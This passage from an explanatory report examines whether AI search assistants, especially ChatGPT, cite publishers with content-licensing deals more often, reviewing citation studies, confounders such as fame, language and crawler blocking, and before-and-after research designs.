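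The clearest sign of a contract in Resoneo's data is a lower word limit on partners' text. The results OpenAI supplies to software developers carry a word limit for each source, normally 200. For 11 websites, including those of Le Monde, The Wall Street Journal and Politico, the limit was 100. All 11 belonged to known licensees, and Resoneo thinks the lower limit comes from their contracts. A copy of ChatGPT's instructions that the consultancy published in March required the model to keep its paraphrase of each source within such limits.

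A publisher might well want to limit how much of its work an answer can use, since a reader who gets the whole story from ChatGPT has no reason to click. But the limit could make the partner less useful to the assistant. If an answer needs 150 words on a French pension reform, ChatGPT can paraphrase an ordinary website for all of them, but it can take only 100 from Le Monde and has to get the other 50 elsewhere.

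Some sites had a limit of only 25 words. They included The Guardian and The Washington Post, which have deals with OpenAI, as well as publishers that don't. Resoneo could not explain why these sites had that limit.

Reddit, which licenses its data to OpenAI, was the only website exempt from the word limits in ChatGPT's instructions, according to Search Engine Land's *Inside ChatGPT Search*. The exemption may come from the licence, or OpenAI may see less legal risk in repeating forum posts than newspaper articles.

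A partner's material can also influence an answer without being cited. When Mohanadasan asked ChatGPT about customer-service software in August, 84 of the 221 results it fetched were Reddit threads, but it cited none of them. The threads may have shaped what it said about the products, or it may have ignored them. We can't tell from the traffic, which shows only what ChatGPT fetched and cited. A study that counted only citations would miss any influence the threads had.

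ChatGPT attaches each citation to a particular passage of its answer, and its data also list runner-up pages that supported the same claim. In a conversation about lawnmowers, Mohanadasan saw ChatGPT cite Better Homes & Gardens, which belongs to OpenAI's partner People Inc., over the specialist site Pro Tool Reviews. In another case, ChatGPT chose a Cloudflare blog post over coverage in The Verge, which is included in Vox Media's deal with OpenAI.

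Two examples that point in opposite directions prove nothing, but a large collection could show whether assistants choose partners' pages more often than other publishers' pages that support the claim equally well. If they did, a deal would be one possible explanation, and the partners' fame would be another.

In Resoneo's data, 85% of citations in instant mode and 31% in thinking mode pointed to addresses that were absent from the search results. Maps and product cards account for some of these, and the model seems to write others from memory, typically the homepages of well-known sites. Those links could have come from familiarity gained in training, but not from a bonus in the reranker.

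### Displaying the links

ChatGPT gives most of its sources little prominence. The median answer in Resoneo's study cited three pages in the text and promoted five to the top of the sources panel. About twenty more were listed at the bottom under "More", where the user had to click to see them.

Sources can also share a citation. When two do, the reader sees the first source's name followed by "+1" and has to open the citation to find the other. A rule that always put the partner's name first would change who got the credit and the clicks, even if the answer drew on the same sources. OpenAI's leaked offer of "priority placement" could have meant something like this.

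At least one partner has had a say in product design. OpenAI's *A content and product partnership with The Atlantic* (2024) says the magazine will "help to shape how news is surfaced and presented" in future products. The Atlantic could benefit without asking for special treatment. For example, it could recommend longer quotations or larger images because they suit its own articles, which would make a local paper that supplied neither look worse by comparison.

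A feed might have a similar effect by accident. If it includes photographs, bylines and dates in a standard format, the software can use them to build an attractive link, while a poorly formatted page gets only a line of text.

Mohanadasan found that ChatGPT displayed football schedules and stock charts as interactive panels without citations. If OpenAI licensed the data for such a panel from one company, users might not learn where the data came from.

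### Google, Microsoft and Perplexity

Outsiders know less about these steps in other assistants. Google has long had its own index of the web, so it needs partners' feeds less than OpenAI does to find articles, though the Associated Press does supply a feed for Gemini. Google also has a step where it could raise partners' results. According to a summary in Resoneo's *ChatGPT adds autonomous web browsing and artifact creation* (2026), it uses 120 "twiddlers", which can move a result after the main ranking. The summary mentions twiddlers for expertise, topic authority, spam and copyright complaints, but none for content deals.

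Microsoft supplies search results to other companies' assistants as well as its own. It says its Web IQ service powers both Copilot and ChatGPT, Rudzki reports. On one ChatGPT account for business teams, Salomon found in June that 93.7% of the sources carried the label "bing", a label Resoneo never saw on its own accounts. If Microsoft ranked publishers in its content marketplace higher or lower than others, the effect could spread to ChatGPT, even for publishers with no OpenAI contract. There is no public evidence that Microsoft ranks publishers this way.

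Perplexity's Comet Plus pool pays publishers partly for appearing in its search results, so the company has to track those appearances. It is not publicly known whether Perplexity ranks these publishers differently from others.

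## Measurements of whether assistants cite their partners more

In most published counts, ChatGPT cites OpenAI's partners more often than other publishers. Google's and Perplexity's assistants show little sign of favouring their own partners. But OpenAI's partners include many of the best-known publishers in the English-speaking world, which ChatGPT would probably cite often even without contracts. No published study separates the effect of the contracts from that of the publishers' fame.

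### The first counts

On 1 November 2024, just after OpenAI launched ChatGPT search, Alex Mahadevan of the journalism institute Poynter asked it about local and national news and classified the first 100 links it gave. Of these, 68 came from sources with an OpenAI deal. When Mahadevan asked what was happening in St. Petersburg, Orlando and Miami, ChatGPT linked to two property blogs and to the New York Post, The Sun and People, which are all owned by companies with OpenAI deals. It did not link to Florida's largest newspapers.

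One person chose these questions and asked them on one day. The count also has no baseline. A 68% share would be remarkable if partners had published 20% of the suitable articles, but about what one would expect if they had published 65%. Felix Simon of the Reuters Institute told Poynter to treat such accounts with caution. He added that it would not be surprising if ChatGPT mostly linked to partners, since the deals let OpenAI display news without attracting more lawsuits.

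In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested instead whether assistants could correctly identify an article. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for its headline, publisher, date and web address. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly.

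The assistants did not reliably identify or cite their partners' articles more accurately than those of other publishers. ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the San Francisco Chronicle, and gave no link for that one, although the Chronicle's owner, Hearst, is an OpenAI partner. Perplexity Pro cited republished copies of three of the ten Texas Tribune articles, although the Tribune was a Perplexity partner. Time, which had deals with both OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers that the tools identified most accurately.

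If OpenAI had been receiving the Chronicle's articles through a working feed, ChatGPT should have recognised more than one of them. The result suggests that early deals did not always bring the expected technical advantages. But ten excerpts per publisher is a small sample, and the researchers ran each query only once. The test also did not measure which publisher an assistant cites when several have covered the same story.

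Yang's data on 366,000 citations, collected between March and May 2025, allow a better comparison, although Yang did not study deals. Users compared two AI systems on each question, so the models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity were asked a broadly similar mix of questions. Yang lists the 20 news sites that each company's models cited most. Eleven of the 20 sites on OpenAI's list belonged to publishers that had already signed with OpenAI, according to the signing dates in *The Complete Guide to OpenAI Partnerships* by Foundation, a marketing agency.

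Those 11 sites, which include the Associated Press, the Financial Times, Axios and Time, received 39.1% of the news citations from OpenAI's models. Only two of them, the Associated Press and TechRadar, made Google's top 20, with 3.9% between them. Each of the other nine could have received no more than the site ranked 20th, so the 11 sites together received at most about 12% of the news citations from Google's models. The same calculation for Perplexity gives at most about 9%. The sites' share of news citations was therefore at least three times as high for OpenAI's models as for Google's or Perplexity's.

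This gap is large, but choosing the 11 sites from OpenAI's own list exaggerates it, because OpenAI's models cite every site on that list unusually often. Reuters, the site at the top of the list, had no announced content deal with OpenAI. It received 22.8% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, about 15 times its share from Perplexity's. The Associated Press, a partner, received 12.2%, about 14 times its share from Perplexity's. OpenAI's models may have favoured news agencies, or Reuters may have had an unannounced arrangement with OpenAI, since its articles later seemed to reach ChatGPT through a separate channel.

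The results may not fully apply to ChatGPT, because companies often supply outside sites with different versions of their models than the consumer product uses. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds*, reports on a test of whether OpenAI's interface for developers (API) can stand in for ChatGPT. The API matched the websites ChatGPT cited more often than it matched the exact pages.

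### The Guardian in ChatGPT and Gemini

*Revealed* (2026), a report by the British think tank the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), found that ChatGPT relied heavily on one OpenAI partner. IPPR put 100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries above Google's search results. The Guardian, which had signed with OpenAI in February 2025, appeared as a source in 58% of ChatGPT's answers. The Telegraph appeared in 4%, GB News in 3%, the Sun in 1% and the Daily Mail in none.

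*AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the study ran in October and November 2025. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the 100 questions, which covered politics, celebrities, entertainment and sport. IPPR turned off personalisation and analysed more than 2,500 links. It counted only links attached to particular passages, because a link listed at the bottom of an answer may not have been used to write it. Repeated links were counted once. Google produced an AI Overview for only 61 of the questions.

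| Assistant | Most-cited news source | Answers citing it | Its share of links to publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The Guardian | 58% | 27% |
| Gemini | The Guardian | 53% | 37% |
| Google AI Overviews | BBC | 52.5% | 41% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 36% | 31% |

ChatGPT's 58% is weak evidence of favouritism, because Gemini's figure was 53%. With 100 questions, chance could easily produce a gap of five percentage points. IPPR would have needed to ask each assistant roughly 1,500 questions to have a good chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The Guardian also made up a larger share of Gemini's links than of ChatGPT's.

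This comparison is useful only if Google was not also paying the Guardian for content in Gemini. No such deal seems to have been public at the time. Google announced a deal with the Associated Press in January 2025, but its pilot programme with several other publishers came in December, after IPPR had finished collecting answers. In March 2026, the marketing software company BuzzStream still counted the Associated Press as Google's only confirmed partner. But Google also pays publishers through News Showcase, so it may have had a financial tie to the Guardian.

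The Guardian also faced less competition in ChatGPT and Gemini than in the other two tools, because the BBC, which blocks many AI crawlers, did not appear in either assistant's answers. With Britain's most popular news source missing, the next most suitable free one would get more of the citations, whether or not it had a deal.

ChatGPT's other leading sources only partly fit the theory that it favours OpenAI's partners. The Financial Times, which came fourth, is a partner, but Reuters and the Independent, which came second and third, are not on Foundation's list of partners. IPPR said the effect of financial relationships on AI answers needed investigating, but did not claim to have shown that the deal caused the Guardian's prominence. It used the results to argue for collective licensing.

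### The OtterlyAI and PressRanger study

The largest comparison is the *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) by OtterlyAI, which sells software for monitoring AI search, and PressRanger, which sells public relations software. It covers 129.3 million citations that seven AI platforms made in June 2026. About 7.2% of them went to news and media sites. The companies matched these with 91 confirmed deals covering 314 publisher websites.

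On ChatGPT, cited pages from OpenAI partners received an average of 10.2 citations, compared with 6.9 for cited pages from publishers with no deal. This 48% difference is the citation premium. The table shows the premium over publishers with no deal for other groups and platforms.

| Publishers | Platform | Citation premium |
|---|---|---|
| All OpenAI partners | ChatGPT | 48% |
| All OpenAI partners | All seven platforms combined | 46% |
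| Signed only with OpenAI | ChatGPT | 112% |
| Signed only with OpenAI | Average of the other platforms | 45% |
| Google partners | Google AI Overviews | Slightly below zero |
| Perplexity partners | Perplexity | About zero |
| Partners of OpenAI, Amazon, Meta or Perplexity | Microsoft Copilot | 61% to 85% |

The results for Google and Perplexity show that a deal does not automatically bring more citations. Copilot cites Microsoft's partners more often, but it also cites publishers that signed with other AI companies more often. Every Microsoft partner had also signed with at least one other AI company, so the study could not isolate the effect of Microsoft's own deals. OtterlyAI and PressRanger conclude that Copilot favours large publishers, which tend to have deals.

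The same explanation could account for much of the 48% premium on ChatGPT. OpenAI's partners had almost the same premium, 46%, across all seven platforms combined. ChatGPT supplied 57.9% of these partners' citations, so it strongly affects the combined figure, but the premium seems to be about 50% on the other six platforms, which OpenAI does not control. The published averages imply that partners' pages received roughly 11.5 citations each on those six, compared with 7.5 for pages from publishers with no deal. This assumes that the combined average counts a page once for each platform that cited it.

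The study's best evidence for an effect of OpenAI's deals comes from publishers that signed with OpenAI and no other AI company. Their pages received 2.12 times as many citations as those of publishers with no deal on ChatGPT, and 1.45 times as many on the other platforms. Dividing the first number by the second removes whatever makes these publishers popular with assistants in general:

2.12 / 1.45 ≈ 1.46

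This leaves a premium of about 46% that is specific to ChatGPT. Similar calculations for publishers that signed only with Google or only with Perplexity leave almost no premium.

The 46% estimates the deals' effect only if ChatGPT would otherwise have favored these publishers as much as the average platform does. Platforms can differ a great deal in which publishers they favor, since Copilot gave some groups of publishers an 85% premium with no apparent reason to reward their contracts. If ChatGPT would have given OpenAI-only publishers the same premium without a deal, the remaining premium would be 2.12/1.85, or about 15%.

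The 112% premium for OpenAI-only publishers is also odd. It is far above the 48% for OpenAI's partners as a whole, so the partners that also signed with other companies must have had a premium below 48%. The OpenAI-only publishers' pages averaged 14.6 citations (2.12 times 6.9). If they supplied a third of the partners' cited pages, the other partners' pages would have averaged about 8.0, a premium of only 16%. But a newspaper that also signs with Amazon should not lose the benefit of its OpenAI contract. Perhaps the OpenAI-only group is small and contains a few sites that ChatGPT cites heavily for other reasons.

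The average number of citations per cited page leaves out pages that received none, so it can miss one of the main ways a deal might help a publisher, which is by getting more of its pages cited. Suppose that ChatGPT cites 100 of a newspaper's pages ten times each and, after a deal, also cites another 100 pages twice each. The newspaper's average would fall from ten to six, even though the deal had raised its total from 1,000 citations to 1,200.

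Best-of lists, buying guides, money advice and product reviews made up 58.8% of the citations to publishers with deals, while dated news articles made up only 5.1%. If the premium reflects favouritism, it probably affects people choosing a laptop or an insurance policy more often than people following an election.

Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI-licensed publishers got 48% more ChatGPT citations in June, study finds*, points out several weaknesses. The study covers one month, and both OtterlyAI and PressRanger sell products related to media coverage or visibility in AI answers. The companies say they also compared partners with unlicensed publishers that received a similar number of citations, but they did not publish how they chose those publishers. The website says that OpenAI "visibly rewards its licensed publishers", but the data support only the statement in its methods section that all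 the findings describe association rather than causation.

### Prominence and clicks

Counting citations would miss a deal that gave partners larger links rather than more links. Press Gazette has reported that OpenAI's deals give partners extra prominence in large feature boxes that appear for certain questions. Data from TollBit, a company that helps websites charge AI companies for access, are consistent with this. According to Abu-Fadel's account of the data, publishers with OpenAI deals had about seven times the ChatGPT clickthrough rate of publishers without them.

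A sevenfold gap is much larger than any of the citation premiums. Some of it is probably due to readers being more likely to click on a name they recognise. To separate recognition from other causes, a study would have to record how each link looked on screen and compare partners with equally famous publishers whose links had the same size and position. Neither the OtterlyAI and PressRanger study nor IPPR's collected that information.

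### Partners that ChatGPT rarely cites

BuzzStream's *Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations?* covers about 4 million citations from ChatGPT and three Google tools, about 14% of which went to news sites. OpenAI partners received 28.5% of ChatGPT's news citations. The Associated Press, the only confirmed Google partner by BuzzStream's count, received 0.77% of the news citations from Google's tools and none from Gemini, even though it supplies Gemini with a live feed.

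The two percentages are not comparable, because BuzzStream counted 17 partners for OpenAI and one for Google. A better comparison would use the share of Google's news citations that went to OpenAI's 17 partners, but BuzzStream does not report that figure. It does report that seven of the ten most-cited news sites across the whole study belonged to OpenAI partners, which suggests that Google's tools cited them often too.

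BuzzStream's Vince Nero doesn't think partnerships lead to citations. His stronger argument is that OpenAI's partners were already among the most-cited news outlets. He also argues that the announcements typically describe the use of content for training, whereas citations come from live search. That misdescribes many of the contracts, since most of the publishers on Foundation's list have licensed their work for display in ChatGPT.

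ChatGPT cites some partners far more than others. Foundation used data from the search software company Ahrefs to count ChatGPT's citations of 33 partner titles on 4 November 2026. TechRadar had 218,809 and The Guardian 142,249, while The Atlantic had 2,216. Business Insider and Politico, both owned by Axel Springer, have been covered by the same deal since December 2023, but Business Insider had 61,204 citations and Politico had 22. Foundation warns that the Politico figure may be unreliable, because Ahrefs recorded more cited pages than citations for that site.

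Ahrefs found a similar spread when it looked only at answers to English-language questions in the United States. *Así cita ChatGPT a los medios con acuerdo con OpenAI* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Ahrefs ranked websites by their citations in 5.5 million ChatGPT answers. Of 85 websites belonging to OpenAI partners, ten were among the 50 most cited and 47 were among the top 500. Vogue led with 42,108 citations, while Vox had 325 and Politico had ten.

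These figures show that a deal is not enough to make ChatGPT cite a publisher often. They don't rule out a modest boost for partners, because a modest boost would add few citations for a site that rarely matches what people ask. If ChatGPT would have cited Vox 270 times without a deal, a 20% boost would bring the count to about 325, still near the bottom of the list.

La Repubblica is a rare example of a famous newspaper whose signed deal may never have started. Its then owner, GEDI, announced a partnership with OpenAI in September 2024. That November, after a warning from Italy's privacy regulator, GEDI said it had not yet supplied any content, and neither side has announced a launch since. La Repubblica still had 11,663 ChatGPT citations in Foundation's count, so ChatGPT evidently cites large newspapers even without a working feed. Le Monde, whose deal has been in force since 2024, had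 18,720, but the two papers differ in too many other ways for the gap to show how much a deal affects citations.

### Other explanations for the gap

The simplest alternative explanation is that AI companies sign the publishers that their assistants would cite anyway. OpenAI's stated preference for trusted, high-quality publishers would have this effect. In the OtterlyAI and PressRanger study, five media groups received 69% of the citations to publishers with deals. A fair comparison would have to match each group with an unsigned publisher of similar size, and the largest groups may have no good match left.

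Quality is even harder to account for. If ChatGPT cites partners more because their reporting is better, the extra citations are good for users and would exist without any deal. Yang classified news sites using ratings from fact-checkers and other groups. Among citations to rated sites, 96.2% of those from OpenAI's models went to high-quality sources, compared with 92.2% for Google's and 89.7% for Perplexity's. So OpenAI's models may rely on its partners partly because the models are more selective. But a rating for a whole newspaper is weak evidence of whether a particular article was the best source for a particular question.

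Assistants can cite partners more than other publishers without favouring them, because the two groups publish in different languages. In the OtterlyAI and PressRanger study, 88.7% of citations to publishers with deals went to English-language publications. Suppose that English pages average ten citations and other pages five, regardless of any deal. If 90% of partners' pages and 50% of other publishers' pages are in English, partners' pages average 9.5 citations and other publishers' pages 7.5, a 27% difference due entirely to language.

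The topics of users' questions can have the same effect. An assistant that receives many questions about televisions will cite sites that review televisions, and OpenAI has signed deals with several large ones. The share of citations that go to publishers with deals also varies by type of outlet. In 16 American industries that OtterlyAI tracked for a week in August 2026, these publishers received 54.7% of the citations to general-interest outlets but 17.2% of those to trade and specialist outlets.

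*What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026), a study of two million citations to about 10,000 web pages, shows how easily differences in citation rates can mislead researchers. It tested advice that marketers give to websites, such as adding lists of frequently asked questions or making pages load faster. Across all websites, pages that followed the advice seemed to receive slightly more citations. When the researchers compared pages only with others on the same website, the advantage disappeared or reversed. Well-established sites followed the advice more often, and they received more citations for other reasons. Among the features of the page itself, the best predictor of citations was how closely the page matched the question.

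*What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from 90 days of answers in two markets, and recommends that researchers hold the website fixed. It also found that an assistant's retrieval explained much more of the variation between pages than the pages' features did. Content deals could influence retrieval, and a study that measured only the quality and format of pages would miss any such influence.

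Crawler access complicates every comparison between partners and other publishers. A publisher that signs a deal usually lets the AI company use its site, while one that refuses may block the company's crawler. Partners could therefore be cited more partly because the company can access their sites. If a partner would have left its site open without a deal, a fair comparison should be only with unsigned publishers that allow the same crawler.

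Differences between platforms matter when researchers use one assistant as a baseline for another. *'AI is now a decision layer for customers'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, in an index by the marketing software company Semrush, ChatGPT cites news more than Gemini or Google's AI search tools do. A publisher could therefore receive more citations from ChatGPT than from Gemini simply because ChatGPT cites more news. Comparing the publisher's share of each assistant's news citations corrects for this, but not for one assistant citing certain kinds of news source, such as news agencies, more heavily than the other does.

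### Comparing citations before and after a deal

A better study would compare how often an assistant cites the same publishers before and after they sign deals. Comparing pages within one website cannot reveal the effect of a deal that covers the whole site. The study would also need a group of similar publishers that did not sign, to show how citations would have changed without a deal. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

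In its simplest form, the estimated effect of the deal is

(partner's citations after / before) / (unsigned peers' citations after / before)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a newspaper's monthly citations on ChatGPT rise from 1,000 to 1,500 after it signs with OpenAI, a ratio of 1.5. If citations of its unsigned peers rise from 1,000 to 1,200 over the same period, a ratio of 1.2, the estimated gain is 25%, because 1.5/1.2 = 1.25.

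The newspaper might also have published an unusually important investigation that month. Comparing ChatGPT with an assistant whose owner has no deal with the newspaper can help to detect this. If the newspaper's citations on Gemini rose by 10% relative to its peers, the gain specific to ChatGPT would be about 14% (1.25/1.10 ≈ 1.14).

No public study of content deals appears to have used this design. The OtterlyAI and PressRanger comparison between ChatGPT and other platforms comes closest, but it covers a single month, so it cannot show whether the partners' advantage on ChatGPT existed before they signed.

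Researchers would need to ask the same questions many times before and after the deal. When Ahrefs asked ChatGPT more than 1,300 questions every day for four weeks, only about a quarter of the pages cited for a question reappeared the next day, according to Blanco. The list of the most-cited websites was more stable, changing by about 14% from one day to the next. Researchers should therefore count citations by website rather than by page, over several weeks in each period.

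Researchers would also need to choose the right starting date. A deal may not affect ChatGPT until a feed begins working, which could be months after the announcement or, as with GEDI, never. They would also need to record when the publisher changed its rules for crawlers. If a newspaper opened its site to crawlers on the day it signed, the study would measure the combined effect of access and any special treatment. A comparison with a newspaper that opened its site at about the same time without signing a deal could help separate the two effects.

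The formula can also overstate the partner's gain, because unsigned peers compete with the partner for the same links. Suppose a partner and its peer each receive 100 citations, and a deal moves ten from the peer to the partner. The formula then gives 110/90, or about 1.22, although the partner gained only 10%. Researchers could reduce this error by using a large group of peers, so that each loses only a little, or by choosing peers that rarely cover the same stories as the partner.

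The unsigned group is essential because changes to ChatGPT itself also affect how often it cites a site. seoClarity, another search software company, found that the number of sources ChatGPT cited per question dropped sharply on 8 March and 19 April 2026, then rebounded. A newspaper that signed a contract in early March might have seemed to lose citations because of the contract. *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)* (Ong, 2026) reports monthly changes among the leading sites ranging from a fall of 46% to a rise of 62%, with nine of the 50 sites new to the list. Swings this large could hide a 15% effect of a deal or make one appear where none exists.

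These swings also affect partners. Reddit, which licenses its data to OpenAI, saw its share of ChatGPT's citations drop in August 2026, according to data from the monitoring company Promptwatch published in Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). In November, Crowe's *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's citations of some major publishers had fallen by up to 90% while their Google rankings stayed stable. If a change affects large publishers more than small ones, small publishers without deals will not be a suitable comparison for a large partner.

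India is one of the better places for a before-and-after study. The publisher of The Times of India and The Economic Times announced its deal with OpenAI on 7 September 2026, and the Indian Express Group announced one the next day. Foundation's guide does not list The Hindu or Hindustan Times, two other well-known English-language papers, among OpenAI's partners. A monitoring company that had saved ChatGPT's answers to Indian news questions since the summer could now compare how often they cited the two publishers with deals, before and after the announcements, with how often they cited The Hindu and Hindustan Times. The comparison would have to start after 8 August, when ChatGPT changed how it cited sources, which leaves about a month of data from before the deals.

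Brazil's results are harder to interpret because Folha de S.Paulo dropped a lawsuit against OpenAI when it signed a content deal with the company in May 2026. If ChatGPT had been citing the paper less because of the dispute, citations of the paper could rise after the deal without any favouritism.

Researchers could also test whether citations fall when a deal ends. Vox Media has sold its brands to two buyers, and neither has said whether the OpenAI deal carries over. If the deal lapsed for one buyer's titles but continued for the other's, and ChatGPT had been favouring partners, its citations of the first group should fall relative to its citations of the second. Researchers would again have to check whether the buyer without a deal had also blocked OpenAI's crawler from its sites.

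## Outlets that disappear: blocking, lawsuits and missing deals

Missing deals can also affect an assistant's answers. A newspaper without a deal may block the assistant's crawler or sue the company behind it, which can leave the assistant with fewer sources. If partners make up a larger share of the remaining sources, they get more citations even when the assistant ranks every page fairly.

Suppose ten equally good newspapers cover a story, three of them are partners, and the assistant cites one at random. A partner gets the citation 30% of the time. If four of the other seven block the crawler, six newspapers remain, and a partner gets it 50% of the time.

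If those four newspapers would have blocked the crawler even without a market for deals, deals did not cause their absence, though they may explain why the three partners are still there. But some publishers may block the crawler in the hope of getting a deal, and if these four did, the market for deals is one reason they are missing. Zhao and Berman (2026), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, suggest that some publishers accept a short-term loss of traffic to strengthen their position in later negotiations.

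### Who blocks, and what remains

In *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026) followed 8,082 news and media websites from January 2022 to December 2025. They used web archives to recover each site's robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages they may collect. They combined these records with traffic estimates from Semrush and ratings of accuracy and political leaning from Media Bias/Fact Check. They generally counted a site as blocking an assistant only if it refused a crawler that fetches pages for answers, rather than one that only collects training data.

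By the end of 2025, 2,613 of the sites had blocked ChatGPT at some point and 2,331 had blocked Perplexity, but only 484 had blocked Claude and 271 Grok. Gemini's total was 2,871, nearly all of it from a setting that also covers training. The sites that blocked were very different from the rest:

| Type of site | Share of all sites | Share of blocking sites, by assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 26% | 47% to 96% |
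| High or very high factual rating | 55% | 85% to 97% |
| Centrist or centre-left | 52% | 75% to 92% |
| Smallest fifth by search traffic | 20% | 0% to 8% |

Zhou and colleagues then calculated the monthly average ratings of the sites that still allowed each assistant access. They weighted each site by its search traffic in 2022, before the blocking began, so that changes in an assistant's ranking could not affect the result. The pools available to ChatGPT and Perplexity became less factual and more right-leaning, because accurate, centrist and centre-left outlets were the most likely to block them. These pools also became more concentrated, with a few large sites making up more of the total. Gemini's pool became more concentrated too, but its accuracy and political leaning hardly changed.

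These shifts were small. The pools' factual scores stayed between about 2.5 and 2.9 on a scale where 0 is best and 10 is worst, and their political leaning moved by less than one point on a 20-point scale. The calculation also treats a site that blocks as gone, which overstates the change if the assistant can still link to it.

An assistant can also choose good sources from a worse pool. In 2025, all five assistants sent their users to more factual sites, on average, than ordinary search did. Perplexity's referrals (visits that began with a click on one of its links) became only slightly less factual as its pool deteriorated. But they became much more concentrated, falling from the equivalent of about 38 equally popular sites to about 17 on the standard index of concentration. Blocking explains little of this, since Perplexity's pool had become only slightly more concentrated. Most of the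 change must come from how Perplexity selects sources or from what its users ask and click.

### Where the lost visits go

Zhou and colleagues found that blocking cut a site's referrals from Perplexity by 46% to 48%, depending on the statistical method. They used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in referrals at sites that blocked with the change at sites that had not. Referrals to the two groups had followed similar trends before the blocks, which makes it more likely that blocking caused the fall. It is unclear why referrals did not drop to zero. Perplexity may have found some of the pages through other companies' search indexes, and robots.txt is only a request, which a crawler can ignore.

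Zhou and colleagues also tested which sites gained when others blocked Perplexity. When sites with a further 10% of the traffic in a size group blocked it, referrals to a remaining site in that group rose by about 52%. The rise was 17% when sites were grouped by factual rating and 4% when they were grouped by political leaning. Almost all of the gain in the size groups went to the largest sites. So when a national newspaper blocks Perplexity, its readers seem to go to another large outlet, and many large outlets have deals with an AI company. The data do not record deals, however, so they cannot show whether outlets with deals gained more than others.

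Displaced readers alone can't easily explain the 52% figure. If sites with 10% of a group's referrals lost about half of them to the remaining sites, those sites' referrals would rise by only about 5% on average. A site that started with very few referrals could gain much more in percentage terms. Perplexity may also have been sending more readers to large publishers for unrelated reasons during the months when many of them blocked.

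As a check, Zhou and colleagues randomly swapped the sites' sizes and ratings, and the gains disappeared. This shows that the gains depend on the sites' real characteristics, but it cannot show whether they came from displaced readers or from other growth at large sites. The loss at sites that blocked is much better established than the gain elsewhere.

Both results depend on Semrush's estimates, which are probably least accurate for small sites. The estimates for ChatGPT have a gap from October 2023 to April 2024, when many publishers were already blocking it, so the before-and-after tests cover only Perplexity. Referral counts also exclude readers who never click, so a newspaper could lose thousands of citations with little visible change in its traffic.

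### Total traffic after blocking

Publishers that block AI crawlers might also lose readers who would have come to their sites directly. Zhao and Berman studied 30 large news sites, 24 of which eventually blocked at least one AI crawler. Total visits fell by about 7% within six weeks of blocking, compared with sites that had not blocked. Three sources of traffic data gave similar figures. One of them, a panel that records browsing by American households, suggests that human visits fell as well as bot visits, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

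After about 20 weeks, the estimated loss was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. In a larger sample of 500 publishers, those ranked 101st to 500th by traffic showed no loss.

Zhao and Berman favour the explanation that assistants mention a blocked newspaper less often, so fewer people think of visiting it. Mentions could hardly fall within six weeks if the newspaper had blocked only training crawlers, because models that had already learned from its articles would still mention it. A study by Yu-Kai Lin, cited in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026), found that news sites lost traffic rank when they blocked OpenAI's search crawler but not when they blocked its training crawler. Zhao and Berman's main results end before May 2024, before ChatGPT search was released, so they provide little evidence of how blocking affects newspapers now.

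### Canada, where publishers sued

A lawsuit may make an AI company more cautious about using a publisher's work, though it doesn't automatically remove the publisher from the assistant's answers. According to *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026), publishers had brought around a dozen claims against OpenAI and six against Perplexity by June 2026. A publisher can sue one AI company while holding deals with others. USA Today Co., which has deals with Meta and Microsoft, sued OpenAI in October.

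Canada's main publishers (the Toronto Star, The Globe and Mail, Postmedia, the Canadian Press and CBC/Radio-Canada) sued OpenAI in November 2024 instead of signing deals. As of March 2026, no Canadian news organisation had a deal comparable to those in the United States and Britain, according to *AI News Audit*, a McGill University study (Bridgman and Owen, 2026).

Bridgman and Owen first asked models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI about 2,267 Canadian news stories, with web search turned off. When a story predated the end of a model's training data, 74% of responses showed at least partial knowledge of it. Of those responses, 92% did not credit or recommend any source.

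They then turned search on and asked about the subjects of 140 recent articles from seven Canadian outlets. When the question did not ask for sources, 54% of ChatGPT's answers and 81% of Gemini's included at least some of the article's distinctive reporting. Across the four companies' models, 52% of answers linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. Results were similar for articles from outlets with paywalls (64%) and free ones (70%), mostly because other sites had published the same facts.

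An AI assistant can use a newspaper's reporting without crediting the newspaper. In one spot check, Claude gave details from a Toronto Star report on a cancelled condominium project but credited them to Toronto Life, a free magazine. In a country with content deals, an assistant could credit such a report to a partner that had only rewritten it.

ChatGPT gave a link in more than 90% of its answers but linked to a Canadian news site in only 29%, the lowest share of the four assistants. Its maker, OpenAI, is the company the Canadian publishers are suing. The audit cannot show whether the lawsuit is the reason, because it did not compare Canada with a country where publishers have deals.

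Bridgman and Owen used another AI model to judge whether an answer covered an article's reporting, and most of the answers that passed covered only part of it. For the search test, they used the companies' cheaper models through developer interfaces, not the consumer products. All the stories came from national outlets, so the audit provides little evidence about how assistants treat local reporting. But in the test without search, the outlets that the models did name or recommend were mostly CBC and a few other national ones. Regional Postmedia papers in cities such as Calgary and Ottawa almost never appeared.

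### Choice or pressure

One view is that these absences respect publishers' wishes, since a newspaper owns its articles and may refuse to supply them to a competing product. The BBC, which was missing from ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers in IPPR's study, had itself blocked many AI crawlers. Another view is that publishers face a threat, because they must sign on the AI company's terms or lose readers to competitors that do.

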